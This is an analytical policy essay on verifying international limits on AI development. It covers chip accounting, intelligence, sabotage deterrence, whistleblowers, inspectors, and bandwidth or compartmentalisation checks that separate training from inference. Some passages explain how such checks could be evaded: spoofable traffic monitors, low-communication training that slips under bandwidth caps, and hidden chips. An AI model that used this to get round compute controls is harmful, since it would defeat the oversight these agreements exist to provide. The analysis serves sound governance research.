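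Smugglers often use simple methods. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, cites reports of sellers using foreign shell companies and relabelling shipments as tea or toys. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted chips also reach China through universities and Southeast Asian ports. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) reports that the United States tracked some AI shipments to see whether they ended up in China. A tracker can confirm one shipment's route, but it can't show how many others took the same route.

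Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace all but about a million. Epoch had matched only 15 percent of the chips to the buildings that house them, but it was looking only for large sites.

Chip accounting can also be biased in ways that adding up random errors does not capture. If an observer has overlooked a smuggling route for years, every annual import figure will be too low, and averaging across years will not correct this. A state can also report chips as scrapped and keep using them. Counting a chip as retired only if someone the observer trusts saw it destroyed reduces this risk, but it is no longer observation from outside.

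### What is the site computing?

Suppose an observer has found a data centre and correctly estimated that it contains 100,000 chips. From above, the data centre could look much the same whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

Outsiders cannot get some of this information even for friendly sites. Epoch AI had permits, company filings and clear satellite pictures for Google's Omaha data centre, in a country that does not restrict such research, but it still labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the site's user "speculative". The outside evidence sets an upper limit on how much computing a site could do, which helps in checking a rule about capacity but hardly helps in checking a rule about what the computing is for.

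To learn what the chips are doing, a state needs signals, cyber or human intelligence. Signals intelligence can reveal who talks to whom, who orders equipment and, sometimes, how much data flows between sites. Encryption hides the content, and a state can keep its traffic on fibre-optic cables that are hard for foreigners to reach. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with missile tests, and their SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, barred each side from encoding a missile's radio signals if this impeded verification. An equivalent ban for AI would be unacceptable, because data centres encrypt traffic to protect their customers.

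A state that intercepts communications has more to find when training is distributed, because the sites have to exchange updates to the model. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that a combination of detection methods would make it "highly unlikely" that a cheater could keep such an operation secret. MIRI supports a pause of this kind, and its conclusion assumes the controls on computing in its own draft treaty. It reached that conclusion by reasoning and did not measure a detection rate.

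Cyber intelligence can reach the most useful evidence, such as training logs, engineers' messages and budgets. A state can hide these by disconnecting the site from outside networks, and it can plant false documents for an intruder to find. Human agents can still get evidence from a disconnected site, but recruiting one who works there may take years. An employee may also become a whistleblower without being recruited by a foreign state.

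Nobody has published a reliable success rate for these methods. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as one of their six verification layers, and satellite images only as a supplement to those layers. They note that states have long experience with intelligence and may be able to use it without the rival's consent, but say its effectiveness is unclear. A government that reveals a stolen training log to prove its case may lose the source that supplied it.

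A nuclear case shows how the methods can complement each other. According to American officials, Syria began building a secret reactor in 2001, with outer walls and a roof that hid its shape. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite pictures but couldn't tell what it was for. In 2007, photographs taken inside the building, which Israeli agents had reportedly copied from a Syrian official's computer, showed that it held a reactor. By then the reactor was nearly complete, and Israel bombed it that September.

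### How soon would anyone notice?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published some of the few numerical estimates for secret AI projects. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to control AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because the largest sites are hard to hide and the governments could trace the others through customer records.

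A comment on *Plan A*, the group's list of further research questions, quotes an estimate that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The range is an 80 percent confidence interval and assumes that both countries do their part competently. The commenter gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would reach the example ceiling in about two days.

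A reply to the comment notes that the median does not yet account for the chance of detecting the project later. It also argues that legal projects would have far more chips, so a secret one would fall behind. This argument is fair if the agreement mainly aims to prevent a secret lead, but poor if a model above the ceiling is dangerous whoever trains it. AI Futures reports substantial uncertainty and says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects.

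When a state detects cheating matters as much as how likely it is to detect it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one that trails by six months. Both countries keep adding computers during the pause, doubling their computing capacity every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumed development at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have many more computers.

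If outside observers have a 5 percent chance of discovering the secret work in any month, they have a 46 percent chance over 12 months, which is above the one-in-three threshold of the earlier deterrence example. Over 5.7 months, the chance is only about 25 percent. Observation that deterred cheating in the first year could therefore fail to deter it in the third, even if the monthly chance of discovery stayed the same.

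In Gan's main example, a voluntary agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, because the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance then costs more than the countries would gain by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The exact times depend on payoffs Gan assumed, and slower growth in computing would lengthen them. The finding that agreements become harder to sustain over time is more robust, and it is a reason to look for construction sites and chip shipments, which can give warning before any training begins.

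### Threatening sabotage instead of inspecting

Some strategists would rely on observation without any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect great powers to disable a rival's AI project if it threatens to give the rival overwhelming superiority or to escape control. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each state has less reason to bid for dominance because it knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

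*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes threats of sabotage that escalate from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. No government has to trust a rival's chips or admit inspectors, but each side needs enough ability to observe and sabotage the other's projects.

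Judging a rival's AI sites accurately enough may be the hardest part of deciding whether to strike them. Suppose a rival's dominance would do a state 100 units of harm, and a strike certain to prevent it would bring 30 units of harm through retaliation and lost trade. The state gains from striking a site if it thinks the site is more than 30 percent likely to be part of a bid for dominance. Suppose also that one large site in twenty is part of such a bid, and that suspicious signs appear at 90 percent of those sites and 10 percent of the innocent ones. A site with the signs then has a 32 percent chance of being a real threat. The state would have reason to strike, although about two in three of the sites it struck on this basis would be innocent.

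Supporters can reply that the state would start with covert sabotage, which does less harm if it is a mistake. But if the loss from sabotage is only 3, sabotage is worthwhile whenever the chance of a threat is above 3 percent. In this example, every large site is above that threshold before anyone has seen a suspicious sign. The option of sabotage could therefore make mistakes far more common, even though each would be less serious.

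Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), prefer deterrence to a race, but they warn that better surveillance and stronger defences could make covert sabotage infeasible. Deterrence would then depend on threats of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable. Between two nuclear powers, carrying out such a threat could do more harm than the AI project it was meant to stop, so the rival might not believe it.

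To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states tell each other in advance which projects would provoke which response, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also suggest making AI projects more transparent, with inspections if necessary. This would help states distinguish threats from harmless sites, but it would require much of the verification that the threat of sabotage seemed to make unnecessary.

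It would also run against the incentives the threat creates. The 1972 promise not to hide missile silos came with a limit on missile defences, so each side could leave its silos in view and still expect to be able to retaliate. A state that expects a rival to attack its visible data centres has good reason to bury some of them, split others into small sites and keep the locations secret.

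## What can whistleblowers, interviews and inspectors reveal?

Someone who works in a rival's data centre may know what it computes, while a satellite may show only that it has been built. Large AI projects need many such people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in companies' technical papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centres and supply their parts. A state that cheats on this scale has to keep all these people quiet or keep most of them from finding out.

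An agreement can let a verifier hear from workers through a whistleblower programme or interviews, and let inspectors see the machines. Which people can help the verifier depends on how the state cheats. The first two columns below follow Baker and colleagues' list, and the third adds what an inspector could see.

| Violation | Who would probably know | What an inspector could see |
|---|---|---|
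| False declaration about declared work | Researchers on the project, the officials who ordered the lie, engineers who faked the evidence | Almost nothing |
| Undeclared work at a known site | The same groups, and staff who manage the computers | That machines are running, but not what they are running |
| Hidden site | Builders, guards, maintenance crews, chip and power suppliers, finance and purchasing staff | The chips, once somebody has found the building |

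Cheating the monitoring equipment may take rarer skills. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier could identify most of the leading ones and give each a chance to report.

### How an international programme would work

An ordinary hotline would not be safe enough, because encryption protects a message only in transit, and an employer could film the office or tamper with an engineer's laptop. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the prover regularly send all relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier guards. Because everyone goes and all visits last equally long, a person with something to report does not stand out.

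Having every staff member make monthly visits is practical for an AI developer but not for the whole supply chain. If each of Llama 3's 529 contributors made one half-hour visit a month, the visits would take about 265 hours, and two rooms would be enough. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, and would need more than 300 rooms each. Baker and colleagues would limit the visits mainly to the most relevant staff.

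The prover might send the wrong people to interviews. The verifier can compare the prover's list of staff with published research and social media, test whether the people sent have the knowledge their jobs require, and check whether the number of staff is normal for the work. Someone the state has told to impersonate an engineer could also reveal the deception.

The two governments would agree in advance on what visitors may disclose. They could allow a general description of a violation and enough detail to investigate it, but forbid anyone from handing over models, data or code. The verifier's questions would also come from an agreed list. If the verifier's officials pressed employees for trade secrets, the employees could tell their own government.

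An employee can help without knowing that a violation has occurred. In the earlier example of a training ceiling, a company declared that it had used 20 trillion tokens when it had used 40 trillion. An engineer who prepared the data might know the true figure but never have seen the declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest a supervised way to show employees what the company declared. The company loads its declarations onto a personal computer. The verifier receives only a cryptographic commitment to them, which it uses to check that they match the declarations the company has made elsewhere. The employee then reads the parts about their own work. A representative of each side watches, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.

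This brings back a small version of the hardware problem. If the prover had rigged the computer, it could show the employee the true figures while giving the verifier the commitment for the false ones. If the verifier had rigged it, it could keep a copy of everything. The parties could use the verifier's machine in a shielded room and destroy it together afterwards. The employee should use it only for reading, and answer aloud in another room.

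The verifier should treat a report as a lead to check. It can confirm that the person does the job they claim, compare the account with the prover's commitments, and then ask for an inspection or a rerun of the suspicious computation. Screening takes a lot of staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. Critics of its programme estimate that 30 to 50 people sift the tips, or about 500 or more tips each.

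### Protecting witnesses from their own state

Whistleblowers often suffer even when they report to their own country's authorities. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and at least four received death threats. Only four are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. At least 87 percent seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, which suggests that a programme can attract reports by making it safer to follow one's conscience. But these were famous people who had succeeded in reporting, and nearly three quarters of the cases were American. The cases are therefore weak evidence about engineers who stayed silent or people who work for an authoritarian government.

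Under an AI agreement, a whistleblower would be reporting their own country to a rival, which many governments would treat as treason. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor its inspection rules protect an informant whose government retaliates. Its draft agreement therefore offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. It adds that states may need a further agreement to ensure that people persecuted for AI whistleblowing qualify for asylum.

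Asylum also has to cover the family, because a state can punish relatives who stay behind. Harack and colleagues suggest permanent sanctuary for the whistleblower and their family in a third country allied with neither side. But no programme could move every parent, sibling and friend, and the state would know from the family's departure who had talked.

Harack and colleagues also describe a way to report a violation without seeking asylum. Each visitor answers one yes-or-no question, and both governments learn only how many answered yes. If three of 500 visitors did, the state could not tell which three, but the verifier would not know where to look for the violation. A programme could offer both routes, with the anonymous question for everybody and asylum for those who bring details. Even then, the state could threaten to punish everyone who knew about the violation if anyone answered yes.

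Paying whistleblowers may help. Beri and Baker recommend giving them a share of the resulting fine, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission pays 10 to 30 percent, and they suggest a higher share for AI. However, a treaty violation may not lead to a fine. A government would also probably see a rival's payments to its engineers as bribery, so a fund that both governments paid into would be easier to defend.

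### Two hundred people who know

If n people know of a violation and each independently has a chance r of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If 200 people each have an independent 1 percent chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. But the state may have found a way to silence everybody at once, for example by threatening their families. If there is a 50 percent chance that it has, the chance that at least one person speaks out falls to about 43 percent.

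| People who know | Chance of a report | With a 50 percent chance that the state has silenced everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 9% |
| 200 | 87% | 43% |
| 400 | 98% | 49% |

Doubling the number of witnesses from 200 to 400 raises the chance of a report in the last column by only six percentage points, and no number of witnesses could raise it above 50 percent. The state can change the chance much more by letting fewer people know. If it divides the work so that only 20 people understand what they are doing, the chance falls to 9 percent. Choosing 200 more loyal people, each ten times less likely to talk, would also lower it to about 9 percent.

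The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and most of them did not know what they were making. Soviet intelligence learned about the bomb's design from a handful of people who did, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Fuchs had passed his security checks, so the project's managers had misjudged his loyalty.

These numbers also determine how much a lack of reports should reassure a verifier. If a verifier initially sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is cheating and then receives no reports, its new estimate should depend on how likely a violation was to produce one. The estimate should fall to about 3 percent if that likelihood is 87 percent, but only to about 12 percent if it is 43 percent.

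Reports can also come too late. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but where the wrongdoing was continuous and had a known end, it typically lasted around three years. In the earlier example, 7,900 hidden chips reached the training ceiling in one year. Monthly visits would at least give each witness a dozen chances to speak during that year.

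### Dimona, Natanz and a false witness

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, showed how much one insider can reveal. American scientists had visited the centre several times in the 1960s without finding its underground plant for separating plutonium. Vanunu worked in that plant and secretly took about 60 photographs. The Sunday Times had a nuclear physicist question him at length before publishing his account on 5 October 1986. Experts concluded from his account that Israel might have built 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed.

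By then Israeli agents had already lured Vanunu from London to Rome and abducted him. He served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret he exposed was not a treaty violation, and Israel kept its weapons. His evidence was excellent, but his treatment would discourage others from doing the same.

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, disclosed a secret nuclear site at Natanz on 14 August 2002. It described the site as a plant for making nuclear fuel. Satellite pictures and a visit by international inspectors in February 2003 helped establish that Iran was building it to enrich uranium. Although the group was wrong about the site's purpose, its disclosure was valuable because others learned where to look. Outsiders still dispute where the group got its information, and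 American intelligence may already have known about the site.

One informant's false account helped the United States make its case for invading Iraq in 2003. The informant, an Iraqi engineer whom intelligence agencies called Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 and sought asylum. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built biological weapons laboratories on trucks, and American analysts relied on German accounts of his interviews. US Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. A few days later, UN inspectors visited the site where the engineer said he had worked and found a wall blocking the route he said the trucks had used. The invasion began the next month. In 2011 the engineer admitted that he had invented the story.

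Offering asylum to protect honest witnesses can also attract dishonest ones. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only for allegations that somebody else can confirm. Asylum cannot always wait for confirmation, so the verifier should grant it without treating the grant as evidence that the witness's account is true.

### Interviews

Unlike whistleblowing, which depends on someone choosing to talk, an interview may expose someone who planned to lie. If ten engineers have rehearsed a false account of a training run, an interviewer can ask each one separately who fixed a fault in the third week, or why the team changed the data. The verifier could then examine the records on any point where their answers conflict. Narrow questions protect secrets, but it is easier to rehearse answers to them, and Harack and colleagues doubt that states would agree to in-depth interviews about their most sensitive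 work.

In November 2002 the Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqis in private and to take them and their families abroad to do so. By 7 March 2003, the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms. None of the interviews took place abroad. After the invasion, investigators found that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons left to hide. People living under a violent government had good reason to refuse an interview whatever they knew, even though their refusals had looked like signs of guilt.

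A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful, but Baker and colleagues say that none exists and do not recommend developing one, because governments could abuse it. A reliable test could also destroy the whistleblower programme, since a state could ask its engineers every month whether they had talked to the inspectors or would do so. An unreliable test would do harm too. Suppose ten of 1,000 employees are lying, and a test catches 80 percent of liars but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest people. It would flag eight liars and 99 honest people.

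### What an inspector sees

An inspector standing beside a computer learns almost nothing about what it is computing. Machines training a forbidden model have the same lights, fans and cables as machines answering customers' questions. Heat and noise may show that the machines are busy. The operator can falsify anything shown on a screen or recorded in a log.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over AI inspectors because nuclear material leaves traces. In 2003 Iran delayed access to a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric and refurbished it before letting inspectors take samples. The inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. A computation leaves no such particles, and once the operator has erased the memory and the records, the room looks the same as it did before the computation ran.

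A state might let inspectors into a data centre because, according to Harack and colleagues, a person using only their senses is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive there. The visitor would see the building's layout, the equipment and the connections, which are what an inspector needs to check. The researchers advise states to keep AI computers away from advanced weapons, so that inspecting the computers does not expose the weapons.

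Inspectors are much better at counting hardware. A million chips, at eight to a server, fill 125,000 servers. If checking one server took five minutes and each inspector worked six hours a day, 50 inspectors could check them all in about 35 working days. Opening and examining every machine would take far longer, and Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections infeasible. They suggest that inspectors check all the hardware once, then return for random visits, after repairs, or when the verifier asks to see a particular place.

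Random visits take little work. If a state moved 7,900 of its million declared chips to a hidden site and left dummy servers in their place, inspectors who checked 380 randomly chosen servers would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. The checks would take one person less than six days, not counting travel. The inspectors would have to be able to recognise a dummy and arrive before the state could move real servers into the sample.

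Inspectors can also look for hidden rooms while a data centre is under construction, as nuclear inspectors do at new plants, but they cannot search a whole country this way. A right to visit any suspicious building would help, but a rival could abuse it to see military sites unrelated to AI.

### How much weight an agreement can put on people

Baker and colleagues consider these methods the most readily available, because they are cheap, have precedents and need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. Harack and colleagues agree that states could set them up quickly, but think them too unreliable to support an agreement alone. They expect whistleblowing to be useful in places such as academic research in open societies, but not in armed forces or secret government projects.

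The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Baker and colleagues also call the effectiveness of these methods unclear. They say it depends on how many accomplices the state needs and how loyal they are. Harack and colleagues' strongest objection is that a state has countless ways to pressure its own people and cannot prove that it has used none of them. Joint control of the interview room doesn't solve this, because the state can threaten interviewees at home the night before.

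An agreement could reasonably rely on whistleblowers, interviews and inspectors to expose a violation that needs a large commercial workforce or a new building. They are much less likely to expose one that needs only 20 trusted officers running a forbidden model on machines the state has already declared.

AI may make the second situation more common. If it did enough of the research that only 20 people knew about the violation instead of 200, the chance of a report would fall from 87 to 18 percent, even if the state threatened nobody. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as the leaders of the organisation and the staff who build and maintain data centres. But the leaders may have ordered the violation, and a maintenance worker who knows where the chips are may not know what they are computing.

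Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train any AI system that does research to report violations and refuse to help with them. A state could skip or remove this training, but anyone who did this or ordered it could become a witness. Verifiers would also need to confirm that the system the state showed them was the one doing the research, which no interview or visit could establish.

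## Are halts and caps easier to verify than rules on how AI is used?

An inspector can see whether a computer is plugged in but not what it is calculating. Negotiators could therefore limit things inspectors can observe, such as electricity, the number of chips and the cables between them. At sites inspectors can enter, halts and caps mostly do require less trust in hardware than rules on how AI is used. However, the stricter the limit, the fewer hidden chips it takes to break it.

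### Four rules

| Rule | What an inspector has to observe | Digital device that both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres switched off | That no power reaches the machines | None |
| Chips gathered at a few guarded sites | How many chips there are, and every delivery and removal | None |
| Large training banned, existing models still in use | Whether groups of chips exchange enough data to train together | None if the fast cables are missing; otherwise a device that limits traffic, possibly one from each side |
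| Approved models for approved purposes only | Which model gave each answer, and what the answer was for | Yes, unless computers that each side trusts separately can replace it |

A halt is the simplest rule to check, and the tools for checking it don't need processors. Ten thousand busy chips draw 20 MW. With the chips off, the site might draw only 0.2 MW, for lights and pumps. Restarting a tenth of the chips would add 2 MW, which even a crude meter on the supply cable would show. Inspectors would also have to look for generators and extra cables, and seal the switches before they left.

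A halt is also quick to reverse. If someone broke the seals on a million chips and ran them together, they could reach the example ceiling given earlier, 10²⁶ operations, in about three days. Inspectors could slow a restart by removing the network cables and storing them in another country.

Gathering chips at guarded sites makes the other rules easier to check, though it does not limit what the chips compute. In the *Summary* of its own verification research, MIRI expects that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras almost immediately with current technology. Cameras contain processors, but the prover can limit what a camera reveals by pointing it at a door.

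A rule about approved models and purposes is much harder to check. Someone has to establish which model produced each answer, which power meters and cable inspections can't show. Cankaya designed his system to cover such rules by recording a data centre's traffic and rerunning samples of it. Even a perfect record would leave some purposes unclear, because a request to find flaws in a power company's software could come from a defender or an attacker. MIRI thinks monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult, though perhaps possible if developers keep the weights secure in a few data centres. Developers have already published the weights of many capable models, and inspectors can't recall them.

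A rule that seems blunt can also be hard to check. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the AI Futures Project's Plan A, mention a requirement that companies use 80 percent of their computing to serve customers and 20 percent for research. An inspector would have to classify nearly everything a company's chips did. It would be easier to verify that a cable is missing, because a cable is a physical object.

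Blunt rules also leave a lot of activity unregulated. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only totals, such as a model's training operations or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert AI development or deployment. A state could obey a training ban while using an existing model to attack its rival's networks.

### Why training needs fast links

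Scher and Thiergart describe two main ways to show that chips are not doing large-scale training. The owner can account for most of the hours the chips ran, or show that the chips cannot do such training.

Accounting for the hours usually requires more trust in hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer prove, without revealing the work itself, that no job in its data centres contributed to a forbidden training run and that the jobs together used all the available capacity. The evidence would come from security hardware built for the purpose, so rivals would have to trust the same hardware.

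Training and inference use networks differently, which makes it possible to show that a set of chips cannot do large-scale training. In standard large-scale training, many copies of a model each process different data. Each copy computes a gradient, a list of how much every weight should change. The copies then exchange and average their gradients before the next step. During inference, a finished model only has to receive a question and send back an answer, and its copies do not need to communicate with each other.

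*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth needed for training and inference with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each group of chips has to send and receive the model's gradients at every step. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 1.34 terabytes, so a ten-second step requires roughly 100 billion bytes per second. For inference, a group of 72 chips that each produce 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token, needs only about 1.4 million bytes per second.

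In their test on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each, training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines. Answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, generating images peaked at around 700 kilobytes, and generating video stayed below one megabyte. A limit of one megabyte per second therefore separated training from all three kinds of inference, except when the machines first loaded a model. The parties would need an exception for loading, such as letting each model in through a server that the verifier trusts to check it.

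This evidence is encouraging but early. The experiment used four chips and small models, while a production cluster may use thousands of chips. The monitoring program also ran on the prover's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable".

### Cutting the cables

A physical limit would be harder to fake. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes grouping chips into fixed "pods", with fast links inside each pod and only slow ones to the outside. It also describes a more flexible alternative, an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or how fast. Rivals should prefer fixed pods because an inspector can see how a pod is wired, whereas an adjustable cap requires trusting the device that adjusts it.

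*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers replacing the high-speed cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, with links of around 100 megabytes per second. It suggests that governments could do this securely with a year's notice. They could also add devices that restrict the traffic further.

The two states don't have to agree on who makes these devices. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from Lucid Computing, which develops such systems, suggests that each state could install its own device on the same cable. The slower one would set the speed, so neither state would have to trust the other's to enforce the limit. The traffic can stay encrypted because the devices only measure how much passes through. Inspectors would still have to open the servers to look for wireless parts and monitor the building afterwards.

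### Training methods that communicate less

Some training methods use slow links more efficiently. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin synchronised their machines only every 500 steps, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the training because each exchange caused a traffic spike of 150 to 200 MB per second.

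A hard limit on bandwidth would slow DiLoCo but might not slow it enough. If each pod could send at most 10 MB per second, about seven times what the 72-chip group needs for inference, sending DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take 37 hours. Standard training, which sends them every step, would run about 13,000 times slower than at ten seconds a step. DiLoCo would run only about 28 times slower if it made an exchange of the same size every 500 steps.

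Whether a 28-fold slowdown is enough depends on the ceiling. To keep a million chips below the example ceiling for a year, the limit would have to make training more than 126 times slower. Lowering the limit to 1 MB per second would make DiLoCo about 270 times slower, but the pod needs 1.4 MB per second to serve customers at full speed. The parties would therefore have to accept slower service or add other obstacles to training.

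Lucid Computing's design adds two obstacles to large training runs. It makes each pod just large enough to run an existing model, so a much bigger one would not fit during training. It also sends each request to a random pod, which makes it hard for pods to cooperate on a single training run. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would take at least 350 times more computing. But it has not built the system or tried to attack it, and an AI model produced the analysis behind the estimate. The company concedes that its guarantees are weaker for smaller models and entirely new training methods.

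Limiting a pod's outside links cannot stop training inside the pod. By Lucid Computing's figures, a pod of 72 recent chips performs 2.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. At that rate, it would take 11 years to reach 10²⁶ operations but 40 days to reach 10²⁴. Limiting outside links is therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on the largest training runs than a very low ceiling.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, is a more serious problem, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that communication limits alone might hardly slow this kind of training, because most of it is inference. A training ban that relied only on removing cables to limit communication would therefore be weakest against a method that developers already use. The essay's author originally doubted that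 governments could develop stronger checks at short notice, but later judged it feasible, particularly for rerunning samples of a model's outputs and checking how its memory is used.

### Proofs of compartmentalisation

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a property called compartmentalisation. It argues that inference naturally has this property and frontier training necessarily lacks it.

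An answer from a finished model depends on the model, the question and a modest amount of computing, so someone with the model could reproduce the answer later without knowing what else the data centre had done. Roughly, a workload is compartmentalised if it consists entirely of small independent jobs like this, each with a limit on its input, output and computing.

Training doesn't divide this way, because each step starts from the result of all the steps before it. To reproduce a late step, a machine needs either all the earlier training data or a copy of the training state, which includes the current weights. According to Lucid Computing's analysis, the training state takes up 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, or 8 to 16 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A question of a million tokens takes up only 2 MB at two bytes per token. The training state is at least four million times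 larger, so a size limit could easily be set between the two.

In one possible check, the operator could give the verifier cryptographic commitments to its models and software, and to a record of all traffic entering and leaving each group of chips. The operator divides the record into pairs of questions and answers, and the verifier picks some pairs at random. An isolated machine runs the committed model on each question, with no other input, and compares the result with the recorded answer. The verifier learns whether the answers matched and whether each job stayed within the limits, but does not have to read the questions or see the model.

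The paper argues that no data centre could pass its protocols during a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to evade them. If that is correct, compartmentalisation would give stronger protection than a bandwidth limit based on today's training methods. The approach requires a complete traffic record and reproducible answers. The isolated machine must also start without hidden data, because a concealed training state would let it reproduce a training step. Even if these conditions are met, the proof covers only the machines that inspectors know about.

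### MIRI's draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers propose both gathering chips and banning large training runs. The draft would prohibit new runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the example ceiling. Developers could add at most 10²³ operations of further training to models that existed before the agreement. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

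States would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Owners could keep their chips, and those with small clusters could use them remotely after the move. The draft also includes detailed rules for keeping the count accurate:

- Each state updates its register of chips at least every 90 days.
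- It gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and waits for approval.
- A broken chip counts as working until the coalition's technical body has certified its destruction.

Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. To train a medium-sized model, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These terms replace trust in chips with extensive disclosure. An authority that may request copies of a new model could learn more about it than a compromised chip would leak, so a government worried about its secrets might find these terms worse than relying on the chips.

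The low ceiling also makes hidden chips more dangerous. Only 79 chips would be needed to reach it within a year, compared with 7,900 for the example ceiling. Satellites have little chance of finding 79 chips, so the drafters would rely on each country's own authorities, with foreign inspectors, to find the smaller sites. That may work well when a company is hiding chips from its government, but not when the government itself is hiding them.

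A ceiling also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. MIRI would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, and check compliance mainly through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. The training ban is fairly simple, but it depends on a research ban that is much harder to define or observe.

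### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

Several prominent groups have asked for a slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, which would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox list the technical work that would support this plan, including devices to verify compliance and kits to convert existing data centres to inference only.

The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have also called for a slowdown, and that Chinese leaders rejected it. The independent evaluators whom Dario Amodei has proposed for American laboratories could tell Washington whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace, without having to trust a rival's chips. But Beijing would have little reason to believe evaluators chosen by Americans, and American companies would probably object to Chinese ones. Evaluators inside laboratories are therefore better suited to helping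 a government check its own companies than to verifying a mutual agreement, unless the two governments agree on whom to send.

### The price of a blunt rule

Critics can reasonably object that a rule nobody will accept is useless, even if it is easy to verify. At the 2025 price in MIRI's draft, a million idle H100s would be about $31 billion of equipment, not counting buildings or lost business. A halt would also stop harmless uses such as medical research. MIRI acknowledges that even its less drastic agreement would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead.

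A strict rule can also make cheating more tempting, so the chance of detection has to be higher. A state with 10,000 hidden chips adds only 1 percent to the total if a million declared chips are running, but those 10,000 may be the most powerful AI cluster in the world if every declared chip is off.

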